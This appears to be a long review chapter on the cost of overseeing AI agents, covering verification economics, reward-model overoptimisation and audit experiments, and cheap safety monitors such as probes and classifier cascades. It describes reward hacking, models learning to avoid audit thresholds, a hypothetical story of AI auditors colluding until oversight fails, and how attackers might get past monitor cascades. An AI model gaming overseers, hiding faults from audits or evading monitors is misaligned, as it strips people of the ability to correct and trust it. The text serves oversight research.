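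Delay can also make an action harder to undo. In tests with files, restoring a saved copy removed the agent's change along with any work that someone else had done since. Deleting a database table that an agent had created also erased a row added later. An action that a reviewer could undo safely after one minute may no longer be safe to undo after 30 minutes.

A company that is unsure can require approval more often, but this quickly becomes expensive. Waghmare and Sufi applied a cautious rule to recordings of 1,209 harmless tasks. The rule would have required approval 1,904 times, or for 22% of the agents' actions. At that rate, the company in the running example would need about 4,500 reviewers. The recordings came from benchmarks, which may contain more consequential actions than ordinary work.

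Making more actions reversible would reduce the need for approval. *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving a snapshot before an agent overwrites a file or changes a database. A snapshot can't undo sent emails, published messages or requests to outside services. *POLAR* (2026) searches for later actions that could undo or compensate for a tool call, and treats external side effects as irreversible. A company could hold outgoing emails for 30 minutes while the agent continues with other work, so reviewers have time to stop a bad one. This works only if the agent doesn't need an immediate reply.

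### Oversight outpaced by automated firms

The same problem can arise across an economy when firms automate both their work and the checks on it. Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) describes a hypothetical future in which AI systems run factories, design machines, manage investments and audit companies. People soon can't judge a factory design or an investment argument, so they judge results, such as whether products sell, account balances rise and cities stay safe in war games.

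At first, correcting problems after the fact works because people eventually recognise what went wrong. An AI adviser puts a client's money into a fraudulent fund, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. Developers respond by penalising AI systems when someone later discovers a fraud. They also audit the auditors and add cameras and other sensors.

But machines later build most of the sensors and the communications between them. People can't tell whether a factory makes weapons or household goods without asking another AI. Some AI auditors report no problem, while more sceptical ones always report problems that they can't demonstrate in a way people understand. Eventually the systems for detecting problems fail without any report showing it, and people lose control. No country stopped earlier, because one that shut down its automated economy alone would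 have fallen behind militarily.

Readers asked why an inspector AI wouldn't expose the plan to earn a reward. Christiano replied that this would work if people could understand the evidence, but that in his story they can't. He calls the story more pessimistic than his expectations. It assumes that alignment is harder than he expects, and it centres on a transition of about three years. A much slower transition would be considerably less frightening, because people would have time to solve the problems.

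Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model a similar race between the cost of automating work and the cost of verifying it. In the simplest version, the cost of automating a task falls in proportion to the available computing power. The cost of verifying it is

w × t / S,

where w is an expert's wage, t is the time until the true outcome becomes known, and S is the expert's experience. For a programming error that a compiler catches, t is a few milliseconds. For a venture capital investment, it is years.

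Suppose agents can do 50% of tasks for less than people's wages, and firms can afford to verify 30% of tasks. At least 20% of tasks are then cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. If computing power doubles, agents can do all the tasks and that share rises to 70%. Firms may deploy agents on these tasks anyway, because they keep the profits while others bear part of the harm. Catalini and colleagues expect firms that do verify to rely increasingly on sampling. They also expect a shortage of experienced reviewers, because automation removes the junior work that gives people experience. Stricter liability would give firms a reason to spend more on verification.

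The gap widens in this model largely because of the assumption that more computing power lowers the cost of automation but not the cost of human verification. The conclusion therefore depends on how well that assumption is supported.

In the model by Jin and colleagues, a firm that a regulator has caught can redesign its harmful conduct so that the regulator must detect it again. The outcome may be full compliance, harm that stops once the regulator recognises it, or endless redesign. Partial investment in AI monitoring therefore leads to congestion, and better monitoring ends the redesigns only above a certain level of investment.

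Suppose, as a simplified example, that a redesign costs a firm 10 and earns it 1 a week until the regulator recognises the new version. If recognition takes 20 weeks, each redesign makes a profit of 10. If better monitoring cuts this to 12 weeks, the profit falls to 2, but the firm still redesigns. The regulator handles 4.3 cases a year instead of 2.6, and the harm continues throughout. The firm stops only when recognition takes less than 10 weeks. *Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI* therefore distinguishes detecting conduct from recognising a new pattern, and argues that effective enforcement depends on how fast agencies learn.

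If AI also makes redesign cheaper for firms, the regulator has to invest more to stop them. When people must review the flags, the false-positive rate matters as much as the intensity of detection.

### Whether checking gets cheaper too

The main reply to these predictions is that AI will also make verification cheaper. Catalini and colleagues accept this for work that is easy to check, such as mathematical proofs, and add that better tools could condense an agent's behaviour into signals that an expert can read quickly. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, argue that future AI systems could do many regulatory compliance tasks cheaply and autonomously. An AI checker can also answer in seconds, which would shorten delays. But in an article for Lawfare, O'Keefe and Frazier say it is hard to predict when this will happen or how quickly costs will fall.

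The cost of each check also has to fall enough to offset the growth in agents' actions. If the number of actions doubles every year and the cost per check halves, the total cost stays the same. If the cost per check falls by only 30% a year, the total grows by 40% a year.

Bartolucci and Vivo show that AI relieves an overloaded team only if it reduces the total human time per case, including later repairs. Suppose AI cuts a ten-minute review to four minutes, but one case in ten then needs 70 minutes of extra repair. The average time per case rises to 4 + 7 = 11 minutes, so the queue gets longer.

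Catalini and colleagues warn that if AI checkers make the same mistakes as the systems they check, a firm could report that it verifies more of its work while more errors get through. Even an independent checker can only predict how a ten-year investment will turn out, and nobody will be able to confirm the prediction for years.

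## Experiments: optimising against a learned overseer, with and without audits

To find out what a learned overseer gets wrong, experimenters need a more reliable measure to compare it with. A single training run can produce hundreds of thousands of answers, too many for people to review carefully, so most experiments use problems with known solutions or treat a larger reward model's scores as correct.

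### Two early results

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues tested the imitation loop on five toy problems, with a program in place of the human expert. The models had to find the shortest path through a network, apply a permutation of 64 items repeatedly, work out a variable whose definition depends on a chain of other variables, add up a function's values over all inputs that match a pattern, and find the root of a tree. To apply a permutation 32 times, for example, the program requested the result of 16 applications, then 16 more starting from that result. The models learned all five tasks almost as quickly as models trained on correct answers.

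The program produced 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations per task at almost no cost. When people provide the judgements, the saving depends on how many careful judgements a language model needs and how often they are right. Later experiments with language models have tested both.

The models in the 2018 experiment only imitated the expert. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens when developers optimise for a learned overseer's score instead. They trained reward models of various sizes on preferences from a fixed "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as true quality. They then raised the learned score by reinforcement learning and, separately, by best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest learned score.

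Their formulas depend on how far optimisation has moved the model's answers from where they started. The usual measure of this is the KL divergence, which for best-of-n sampling is about ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is its square root, the gain in true quality is

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α describes how fast quality rises at first and β how strongly overoptimisation counteracts the rise. Both have different values for the two methods. If α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n sampling, keeping the best of 16 answers gains 0.99, and keeping the best of 256 gains 1.22. The gain peaks at 1.25, with about 1,400 answers. Keeping the best of a million gains only 1.02, hardly more than the best of 16, although the learned overseer scores that answer much higher.

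Both coefficients change smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count, and larger reward models allow higher maximum quality. A developer can therefore use small reward models to estimate the quality that a larger one would allow. When the optimised model was larger instead, it started out better and gained less from optimisation, but the gap between score and quality was about the same, and quality peaked at about the same KL divergence.

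*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reused this design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and learned overseers of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The experimenters trained these overseers on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and kept the best of up to 8,192 answers. A different formula, combining a square root and a logarithm, fitted well across model sizes, levels of noise in the preferences and optimisation methods.

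*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways other researchers have tried to reduce overoptimisation, including combining several reward models, penalising answers the reward model is uncertain about, and correcting for features such as length. Repeating the process of collecting preferences and training also helps, but less each time.

### What models learn from an overseer's mistakes

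Wang and colleagues wanted to know where the excess score comes from. They used three families of small open models, Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2, both as the models to optimise and as the basis for learned overseers. All the overseers learned from one pool of comparisons. After 20,000 comparisons, the Qwen overseer picked the better of two answers 86.6% of the time, against 79.7% for the Llama overseer. For a fair test, they trained another Qwen overseer on only 3,000 comparisons. The Qwen and Llama overseers they used for reinforcement learning were both right 79.8% of the time.

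The experiments used the average score of two larger reward models, each with 8 billion parameters, as a proxy for true quality. As a check, two judges based on Gemma 4, a model family unrelated to the others, compared pairs of answers and agreed with that average about 86% of the time.

The main result is the share of the gain in score that no gain in quality backs:

unbacked share = 1 − (gain in quality / gain in score).

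The unbacked share is the fraction of the gain in score that isn't matched by a gain in quality. For example, if training raises the score by 2 standard deviations and quality by 1.2, the unbacked share is 40%. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, the unbacked share was between 41% and 66%. In one run, it rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. Quality stopped improving after step 370, so nearly all the later gain in score was unbacked.

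The researchers then asked the models about 300 studies, laws, novels, prizes, towns and companies that don't exist. An honest model would say that it can't verify them. The researchers also asked 300 ordinary factual questions. The table shows the results before and after training.

| Model | Overseer | Unbacked share of gain | Invented details | Ordinary questions left unanswered | Ordinary questions answered correctly |
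|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Before training | – | 83% | 10% | 41% |
| Llama | Before training | – | 95% | 21% | 35% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 41% | 97% | 10% | 35% |
| Llama | Qwen | 61% | 100% | 10% | 30% |
| Qwen | Llama | 43% | 17% | 67% | 21% |
| Llama | Llama | 66% | 30% | 98% | 2% |

The two overseers were equally accurate on average, but models trained with them learned different habits. On answers from before training, the Qwen overseer scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations higher than honest uncertainty. Models trained with it invented details almost every time. The Llama overseer gave higher scores to displays of diligence, such as explaining how to look something up, so models trained with it stopped answering questions.

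Both models already invented details in most cases before this training, so the Qwen overseer mainly reinforced an existing fault. The Llama overseer had a larger effect, sharply reducing invented details. A developer who tested only for invented details would have considered that a success and missed that one of the models now answered almost nothing.

Neither overseer penalised a model for agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion. Within each model, answers that followed the suggestion scored about the same as those that didn't, although their true quality was 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower. Without a penalty, this habit persisted through training but changed little, whereas a fault that earned extra score became more common.

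Some of the other strategies were easier to see, and the researchers measured their effects by removing one feature at a time from the answers and scoring them again. For the Qwen model with the Qwen overseer, headings, lists and other formatting accounted for 35% of the unbacked gain. For the Qwen model with the Llama overseer, average length grew from 218 to 847 tokens (pieces of words), and the association with length accounted for about 30% of the gain. Length, formatting and the other features they could remove together explained at most half of the unbacked gain, so a developer who corrected for all of them would still have much of the problem.

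Quality levelled off in these runs, whereas the 2022 formulas predict that it collapses under strong optimisation. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a penalty that kept the model from moving too far from its starting point. In an exploratory run with a weaker penalty, quality fell 0.067 standard deviations from its peak. The penalty limits the damage from overoptimisation, but the later gains in score still don't reflect gains in quality.

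Increasing the number of careful judgements helped a great deal. When the researchers kept the best of 64 answers, the average unbacked share fell from 42% for overseers trained on 5,000 comparisons to 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000. At 10 minutes per comparison, a person would need about 830 hours for the smallest set and about 13,300 for the largest.

Choosing an overseer from a different family helped less. Overseers gave answers from their own family a bonus of 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations, but this bonus existed before optimisation and didn't grow. At equal optimisation by reinforcement learning, the unbacked share differed by 0.2 percentage points between related and unrelated pairs. The 95% confidence interval runs from −10 to +10 points, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate effect. It tested scores for ordinary chat answers, not a monitor's ability to spot harmful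 actions.

### Auditing the training signal

Wang and colleagues next added random audits to training, using the Qwen model with the Qwen overseer. Each audit replaced the learned overseer's score with the average score from the two larger reward models. If the learned score exceeded that average by more than a set tolerance, the model also received a penalty proportional to the excess.

Suppose the overseer scores an answer 2.0, its true quality is 0.5 and the tolerance is 1.0, so the excess is 0.5. With a fine rate of 5, the audited answer earns 0.5 − 5 × 0.5 = −2. With a fine rate of 50, it earns −24.5. The researchers paired higher fine rates with rarer audits to keep the expected fine the same: a rate of 50 with 2% audits, 20 with 5%, and 5 with 20%. In Becker's model of deterrence, these combinations should work equally well.

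Gemma 4 judges then compared the model's answers to 300 prompts before and after training. Each run produced 307,200 answers (600 steps of 64 prompts with 8 answers each). The approximate numbers of audits in the table come from this total.

| Training | Audits | Answers that judges preferred to the original model's |
|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0 | 66.6% |
| 2% random audits, fine rate 50 | 6,100 | 67.2% |
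| 5% random audits, no fine | 15,400 | 68.0% |
| 5% random audits, fine rate 20 | 15,400 | 70.9% |
| 20% random audits, fine rate 5 | 61,400 | 71.4% |
| Targeted audits, fine rate 20 | 25,200 | 73.1% |
| Larger reward models score every answer | 307,200 | 75.7% |

At the same expected fine, frequent audits with small fines worked better than rare audits with large ones. Across audit rates of 2%, 5% and 20%, the win rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the audit rate (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.5 points). But nearly all of the rise came between 2% and 5%, and the three runs at 5% varied much more than those at 2% or 20%, so it isn't clear where the benefit levels off.

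Compared with no audits, auditing 5% of answers added about 0.28 points per thousand audits, while auditing 20% added only about 0.08. If each audit were a careful 10-minute review, moving from 5% to 20% would take about 7,700 more hours and gain half a point. Scoring every answer with the larger reward models gained 9.1 points over no audits, and auditing 5% achieved almost half of that gain with a twentieth of the checks.

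Rare audits with severe penalties probably failed because a few heavily penalised answers dominated each reinforcement learning update. Each answer's effect on the model depends on how its reward compares with those of other answers to the same prompt. At a 2% audit rate, the lowest value of this comparison was −28.7, against −7.5 at 20% and −1.3 without audits. The usual economic argument that a company can save on checks by raising the penalty assumes an offender who responds only to the average penalty. The researchers didn't rescale rewards by their spread, and a developer who did might get a different result.

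Fines seem to matter as well as corrected scores. At a 5% audit rate, replacing the score raised the win rate by 1.4 points without a fine and by 4.3 points with one. Rare severe audits cut the unbacked share from 41% to 20%, but judges hardly noticed an improvement. The judges' preferences are better evidence, because the audits used the same reward models that define the unbacked share, which therefore partly measures what the training rewarded.

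In the targeted audits, the researchers checked an answer whenever the Qwen overseer scored it well above a Llama overseer. The win rate was 2.3 points higher than with 5% random audits, but the confidence interval (−1.0 to 5.3) includes zero. The researchers had set the threshold to select 5% of answers, but the overseers disagreed more as the model changed, and the audit rate rose to 8.2%. Per thousand audits, the two methods raised the win rate by about the same amount.

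A model can also learn to exploit a fixed threshold during training. The researchers looked for an excess of answers just below the threshold, a method economists use to detect tax avoidance. They found 3.7% more than a smooth curve would predict, compared with 0.1% more in a run with random audits. The interval for the difference runs from −0.2% to 7.6%, so this is at most an early sign that the model was learning to avoid audits.

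Two cheaper remedies produced worse answers than training without audits did. A length penalty reduced the win rate to 60.4%. Using the lower of two overseers' scores reduced it to 61.4% but also cut the unbacked share to 22%.

All of these models have only 1 to 2 billion parameters, and the researchers ran the audit experiment on one pair of model and overseer. Reward models did the auditing, so every audit was instant, consistent and by definition correct. A human reviewer would be slower and would sometimes penalise good answers. The faults were common and visible in the text. If only one answer in 10,000 had been harmful, a run would have produced about 31 harmful answers, and auditing 5% of answers would have covered one or two of them. The experiment is evidence that modest auditing can correct common faults, but it has little bearing on rare harm or on an agent that hides what it did.

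### An auditor that learns too

Agarwal and colleagues trained the auditor along with the solver, the model it audited. Both were based on the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Coder. Given a programming problem, the solver either wrote code or abstained. The auditor either wrote a test that it predicted the code would fail or let the code pass. The system checked whether the code was correct by running it against the benchmark's own tests.

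The researchers valued a correct answer that the auditor let through at 1, a wrong answer that it caught at 0.5, an abstention at 0.1, a false alarm at −0.3 and a wrong answer that nobody caught at −1. A controller used these values to choose the training rewards. It picked one of eight sets of rewards for the two models, trained both for a while, measured the resulting value and picked again, 80 times in all.

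They compared this with two systems whose rewards stayed fixed and with training the solver alone. They measured the share of all problems on which the solver submitted wrong code, which they call hallucination.

| Training method | Wrong code after training |
|---|---|
| Solver alone | 62.2% |
| Solver and auditor, simple right-or-wrong rewards | 60.8% |
| Solver and auditor, fixed default rewards | 59.8% |
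| Solver and auditor, changing rewards | 28.6% |

The rate began at 61.9%, so changing the rewards was the only method that had much effect. It led to 52% fewer wrong answers than the best alternative. On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a different programming benchmark, the rate was 56.75% with changing rewards, 32% lower than the 84% with simple fixed rewards.

Much of the improvement came from abstaining. When the researchers forced the trained solver to attempt every LiveCodeBench problem, it failed 85% of the time, about the same as the model before training. On the problems it would have skipped, it failed 99% of the time. It had learned to recognise problems it couldn't solve, which is useful to a company that would otherwise deploy broken code. But it solved fewer LiveCodeBench problems than the solver with simple fixed rewards. It also did worse there than the original model by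 the researchers' own scale of values, because it abstained so often.

Deterrence also weakened auditing in the system with default rewards. About halfway through training, the auditor let the code pass 99.7% of the time, and undetected errors kept the system's value negative. Changing the rewards kept the auditor active, but the researchers ran each method only once, so chance may explain some of the difference.

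In another run, they replaced the auditor with a 3-billion-parameter model, less than half the solver's size, and the system still reached a value of 0.17. This is weak evidence that a small auditor catches errors as well as a large one, because the solver accounts for most of the value. In a separate test, the fully trained solver reached 0.21 with the fully trained auditor and 0.18 with an auditor that had received none of this training.

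During training, the system ran the benchmark's tests on every submission instead of rationing careful checks, so this experiment doesn't measure how much review an auditor could save. Agarwal and colleagues propose a version with random human review of answers that nobody flagged, but they haven't tested it.

### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

A company with a fixed budget for training an overseer can buy a few careful judgements or many quick ones. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) tested this choice on yes-or-no versions of standard language tasks, such as reading comprehension. Mallen and Belrose priced a correct label at $1 and a label from a small, less accurate model at 10 cents. They trained Llama-3 8B on the cheap labels first and then on the correct ones, and looked for the best mixture at each budget.

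| Budget | Accuracy with the best mixture | Share of labels that were cheap |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

On a very small budget, buying only cheap labels works best, because the model learns almost nothing from a handful of good ones. Once the model has been trained on enough cheap labels, more of them add little, and good labels become worth their price. On a budget of $257, the best mixture was roughly 1,200 cheap labels and 135 good ones. When the budget covers thousands of good labels, buying only good labels works best.

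If a good label is a 10-minute careful review, the largest budget in the table is about 680 hours of work. The company in the running example planned to collect 50,000 careful reviews, which is well beyond the point where cheap labels helped in this experiment, though harder tasks could move that point.

Active learning, which gave the good labels to the examples the model was least certain about, raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at $257 and made no difference at the larger budgets. It also added delay, because careful labelling could start only after the first stage of training. Putting two labelled examples in the prompt was cheaper and raised accuracy by five points at the $65 budget.

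Larger models needed fewer good labels. On MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, even 1,024 good labels did not reliably bring out the knowledge in Llama-3 8B, but 256 were enough to bring out most of the knowledge in the 70-billion-parameter version. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten labelled examples. This supports Shlegeris's suggestion that developers of larger models might do best with fewer, more expensive labels. But Mallen and Belrose call the evidence weak, because OpenAI's earlier training may have made this test easy for GPT-4o-mini.

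Their tasks were also much easier to label than an agent's actions. The two possible answers were about equally common in the data, whereas harmful actions are rare. Their good labels were the correct answers, which human reviewers can't always supply.

### Mistakes in the careful judgements

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied people who judged answers from an AI they knew was usually right. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. Each had two possible answers, and few participants knew the subjects well.

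In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions before and after talking with a language model. They were right 55% of the time before and 71% after. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so people would have done better by accepting every answer it gave.

Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, a simple version of debate. This didn't significantly improve overall accuracy, but in an exploratory analysis, Recchia and colleagues found that it helped on the questions the model got wrong. Those are the cases where oversight matters, so a protocol that improves accuracy on them may be worthwhile even if average accuracy stays the same. However, the benefit didn't reappear in their second study, which gave people a different kind of help.

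The second study was closer to careful review. The researchers paid 106 freelancers $17.50 per question to judge 48 answers from GPT-4, of which 36 were right. The freelancers could search the web for about 20 minutes on each question, and half also received a list of points to check that GPT-4 had written. Freelancers judged correctly 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it. Experts thought only about 40% of the points were likely to be useful.

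Participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. A long answer contains many true statements, and someone who confirms a few of them may come to trust the conclusion too. Participants in the second group who could earn another $15 for each correct answer showed the same pattern. Giving reviewers more time may therefore not correct errors they have already accepted.

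These errors are particularly harmful in training data. Someone who accepted all 48 answers would label 75% of them correctly, but every mistake would be approving a wrong answer. An overseer trained on those labels would learn to approve whatever GPT-4 wrote. Ten people who searched the web without seeing GPT-4's answers were also right 73% of the time. Their mistakes couldn't come from deferring to the AI, so their labels might train a better overseer even though they were no more accurate. The experiment didn't test this, however, and the sample was very small.

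The clear benefit that earlier studies found from working with an AI may have depended on what people already knew. Recchia and colleagues re-examined a 2022 experiment in which people and a model together did better than either alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. The participants overall may have succeeded by answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. That strategy becomes less useful as models become able to answer every question their reviewers can.

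Accuracy varied greatly among the ten people who worked without AI. Two were right on about 90% and 88% of questions, better than any of the 106 freelancers. If a model could learn to check answers as they did, a developer could copy the best reviewers instead of the average one. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 72 records of how these two people had researched questions, then had it write similar records for 362 new questions. Using those records didn't make its answers more accurate than asking it directly. The model only described searches and didn't carry them out, but a separate system that broke answers into facts and checked them with real web searches didn't improve accuracy either.

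## Experiments: how much detection a cheaper monitor gives up

The running example assumed a monitor that catches 90% of harmful actions, wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones and needs very little computation. Several teams have built low-compute monitors and measured what they miss. Most of these monitors look for dangerous requests to a chatbot, such as questions about making biological weapons. Others check records of an agent's work, which is closer to what the company needs.

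### Reusing the main model's computation

A separate classifier processes every prompt from scratch, although the model it protects also processes the same text. To avoid this duplication, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic built monitors from the main model's own intermediate results. They compared these monitors with separate classifiers in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025).

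A language model passes text through layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. This weighted sum is almost the only extra computation. The team's other monitor is a copy of the model's final layer, retrained to classify prompts as harmful or harmless. It shares all the earlier layers with the main model. Retraining changes only the copy, so it doesn't affect the main model's answers.

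A probe can score every token, so developers have to combine the scores. If they average over the whole prompt, a short dangerous passage in a long prompt has almost no effect. The team did better by taking the highest value of a running average, in which the newest score and the previous average each count for half. If ten consecutive tokens in a 1,000-token prompt score 1 and the others score 0, the plain average is 0.01, but the running average peaks at 0.999.

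The monitors learned from about 70,000 prompts that Claude models had written, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. The researchers tested them on separate data that included about 6,500 harmful prompts, of which 2,500 came from people who had succeeded in drawing harmful answers from other Claude models. Many of the harmless test prompts looked dangerous, so false alarms were more common than they would be in ordinary use. The researchers compared recall at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, giving extra weight to the low rates that a deployed monitor needs.

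| Monitor | Extra computation, as a share of the main model's | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 25%, 9%, 2% and 0.6% | The standard for comparison |
| One retrained layer | about 4.25% | Slightly better than the 25% classifier |
| Probe after an added question | 3% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Probe with running average | about 0.1% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
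| Probe with plain average | about 0.1% | Worse than the 0.6% classifier |

The "added question" was whether the text contained harmful biological information, and the probe read the activations at the end of that question. This takes more compute because the main model has to process the extra text. The figures for the retrained layer and the two probes that use the least compute are only illustrative because Anthropic keeps the details of its models secret. Retraining up to 16 layers instead of one brought no clear improvement.

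On data like its training data, the retrained layer made much larger errors than separate classifiers that did equally well in the test. A developer who chose a monitor by its performance on familiar data would probably have rejected the retrained layer. The researchers think it performs better on unfamiliar prompts because it builds on a larger model.

They also tried cascades in which a monitor that needs little compute passed suspicious prompts to a classifier as large as the main model. With a retrained layer or a running-average probe as the first stage, this cut compute more than tenfold without significantly reducing detection. The probe was the best first stage when the total had to stay below 5% of the large classifier's compute. Some cascades did slightly better than the large classifier alone because the two stages made different mistakes, so the first stage removed more false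 alarms than correct detections.

Nobody attacked these monitors directly. The people who wrote the 2,500 successful prompts were attacking other classifiers and knew nothing about the probes. An attacker who knows about a cascade only has to fool its first stage. The separate classifiers might have done better with more training data, which would narrow the probes' advantage.

### From test sets to real traffic

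Anthropic had already built a system of separate classifiers, which it described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). One classifier read users' prompts and another read the model's answers. Claude models generated the training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The system added 23% to the computation needed to run the model and refused 0.38% of real requests, which limited its use.

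In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) redesigned the system in several steps. They first replaced the two classifiers with one that reads each answer together with its prompt, which made the system harder to fool but 50% more expensive. Then they put a model a third of the size in front of a newer version of this classifier, and the small model passed about 10% of traffic on to it. In the final version, a linear probe replaced the small model and passed on about 5.5%.

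A red team, people paid to find a system's weaknesses, tested each design with eight forbidden questions. In the table, an attack is a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Computation relative to the older design | Real requests refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
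| Older design, two classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries |
| One classifier for prompt and answer | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 queries |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 queries |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 queries |

If the older design adds 23% to the main model's computation, as it did in 2025, the final one adds about 0.8% (3.5% of 23%). The cascade accounts for only part of the fortyfold reduction from the single classifier, because newer models and more efficient software cut the large classifier's computation to about a third before the team added a first stage.

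Replacing the small classifier with a probe saved so much compute because the small classifier accounted for about 77% of the cascade's total. It used a third as much compute as the large classifier but ran on every exchange. For every 100 exchanges, the cascade therefore used as much compute as about 43 runs of the large classifier, 33 for the first stage and 10 for the second. A probe uses almost no compute, so the cascade with a probe needs only the 5.5 runs of its second stage, about an eighth as much.

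The fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% exaggerates the improvement, because the older design refused only 0.073% in the 2026 comparison. The final design also refused slightly more than the two before it. The team measured the final rate by scoring a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on the results. Since some of the flagged requests may have been harmful, 0.05% is roughly an upper limit on the false-positive rate. At that rate, the company in the running example would have at most about 500 false alarms a day instead of 9,999. However, these classifiers detect one narrow subject that rarely comes up in ordinary conversation, whereas an agent can do harm in many unrelated ways.

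Nobody knows the recall on real traffic, because nobody has labelled the requests that the system let through. The red-team results instead measure how hard it is for a determined attacker to find a weakness. The red team spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design. It found one high-risk attack, after 30 hours, and no attack that answered all eight questions with half the detail of the unprotected model's answers.

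The vulnerability rates are very uncertain because the red team had so few successes. If the final design had been as vulnerable as the older one, the red team would still have had about a 12% chance of finding no more than one such attack in 198,000 queries. The designs also protected different models, and the team changed the questions and the red team's pay between some of the tests. The results are good evidence against a large loss of protection, but not enough to rank the newer designs. When the red team tested the small classifier followed by the large one, it found no attack that got the model to answer every question, but experts outside the programme later found some using automated tools and substantial effort.

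### Teaching a probe to wait for evidence

The 2026 probe scores an answer while the model is still writing it. This makes training harder because the labels apply to whole exchanges, and a harmful exchange may begin exactly like a harmless one. If equal numbers of both share an opening, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a 50% probability of harm during that opening. A single confident flag blocks the rest of the answer, so a probe that flags harm too early would stop many harmless answers.

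To deal with this, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues averaged the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token couldn't trigger a flag. They also weighted each position's training error by e^z, where z is the averaged score there. If z is −3 at one position and 3 at another, the second gets 99.75% of their combined weight. Training therefore barely penalises the probe for treating the harmless opening of a harmful exchange as harmless, but heavily penalises a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange.

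In a test on about 7,000 recorded red-team exchanges, the probe did best with both changes and activations from every layer, and about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against it. It did better than the small classifier and almost as well as the large one when all three were set to refuse 0.1% of a standard collection of chats. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers, so biologists would probably notice the difference.

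The probe's mistakes overlapped less with the large classifier's than the other classifier's mistakes did. Averaging the probe's score with the large classifier's therefore worked better than averaging the two classifiers' scores, even though a second classifier takes far more compute than a probe. This supports the theoretical point that adding a check based on different evidence helps more than adding another of the same kind.

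On the recorded exchanges, a cascade of probe and classifier was more robust than running the large classifier on everything, and it used a hundredth of the computation. In real traffic, the probe passed 5.5% of cases to the classifier, so the saving was closer to a factor of 18. A developer who uses a test set to budget for reviews or computation can easily underestimate how many cases a monitor will pass on.

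### Where probes lose detection

A probe may fail on text that differs from its training data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* tested this at Google DeepMind with requests for help with cyberattacks, which often resemble legitimate security work. The team trained most of its probes only on short prompts, then tested them on other kinds of prompts, including ones that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The team also had three Gemini models classify the same prompts.

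| Monitor | False alarms on ordinary coding requests | Short attacks caught | Very long attacks caught | Attacks spread over several turns caught | Attacks rewritten by an AI caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 91% | 94% | 86% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 84% | 87% | 79% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.7% | 89% | 45% | 73% | 58% |
| DeepMind's selected probe | 0.7% | 91% | 97% | 74% | 58% |
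| Linear probe with plain average | 1.05% | 86% | 1% | 37% | 52% |

The linear probe caught 86% of short attacks but almost none of the very long ones, for the reason that led Anthropic to use a running average. DeepMind's selected probe takes a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens, with more weight on tokens it has learned to treat as relevant, and uses the highest result. Training another design directly on long prompts achieved similar accuracy but made training 22 times as expensive.

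The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the Gemini monitors. Its error on DeepMind's combined measure was 2.64%, close to Flash's 2.04%. But that measure weights false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks. For a developer who worries mainly about missed attacks, the difference is much larger, because the probe missed 42% of the rewritten attacks and Flash missed 21%.

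Probes take so little compute to train that the team could train 100 copies of each design from different random starting points and keep the one that did best on a separate set of prompts. This lowered the error a little, but choosing a better design lowered it more than 13 times as much as picking the best copy typically did.

DeepMind's cascade uses two thresholds. The probe decides alone when its score is very low or very high and passes the cases in between to a Gemini model, so unlike the company's monitor, it doesn't send its most confident flags to a second check. A cascade of the probe and Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error fell further when the probe passed on about 8% of prompts, but beyond some point, passing on more prompts raised it again.

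Most of the results in these comparisons overlap within their uncertainty. They are better evidence that the cascade loses little than that it improves on Flash. DeepMind also found that its methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

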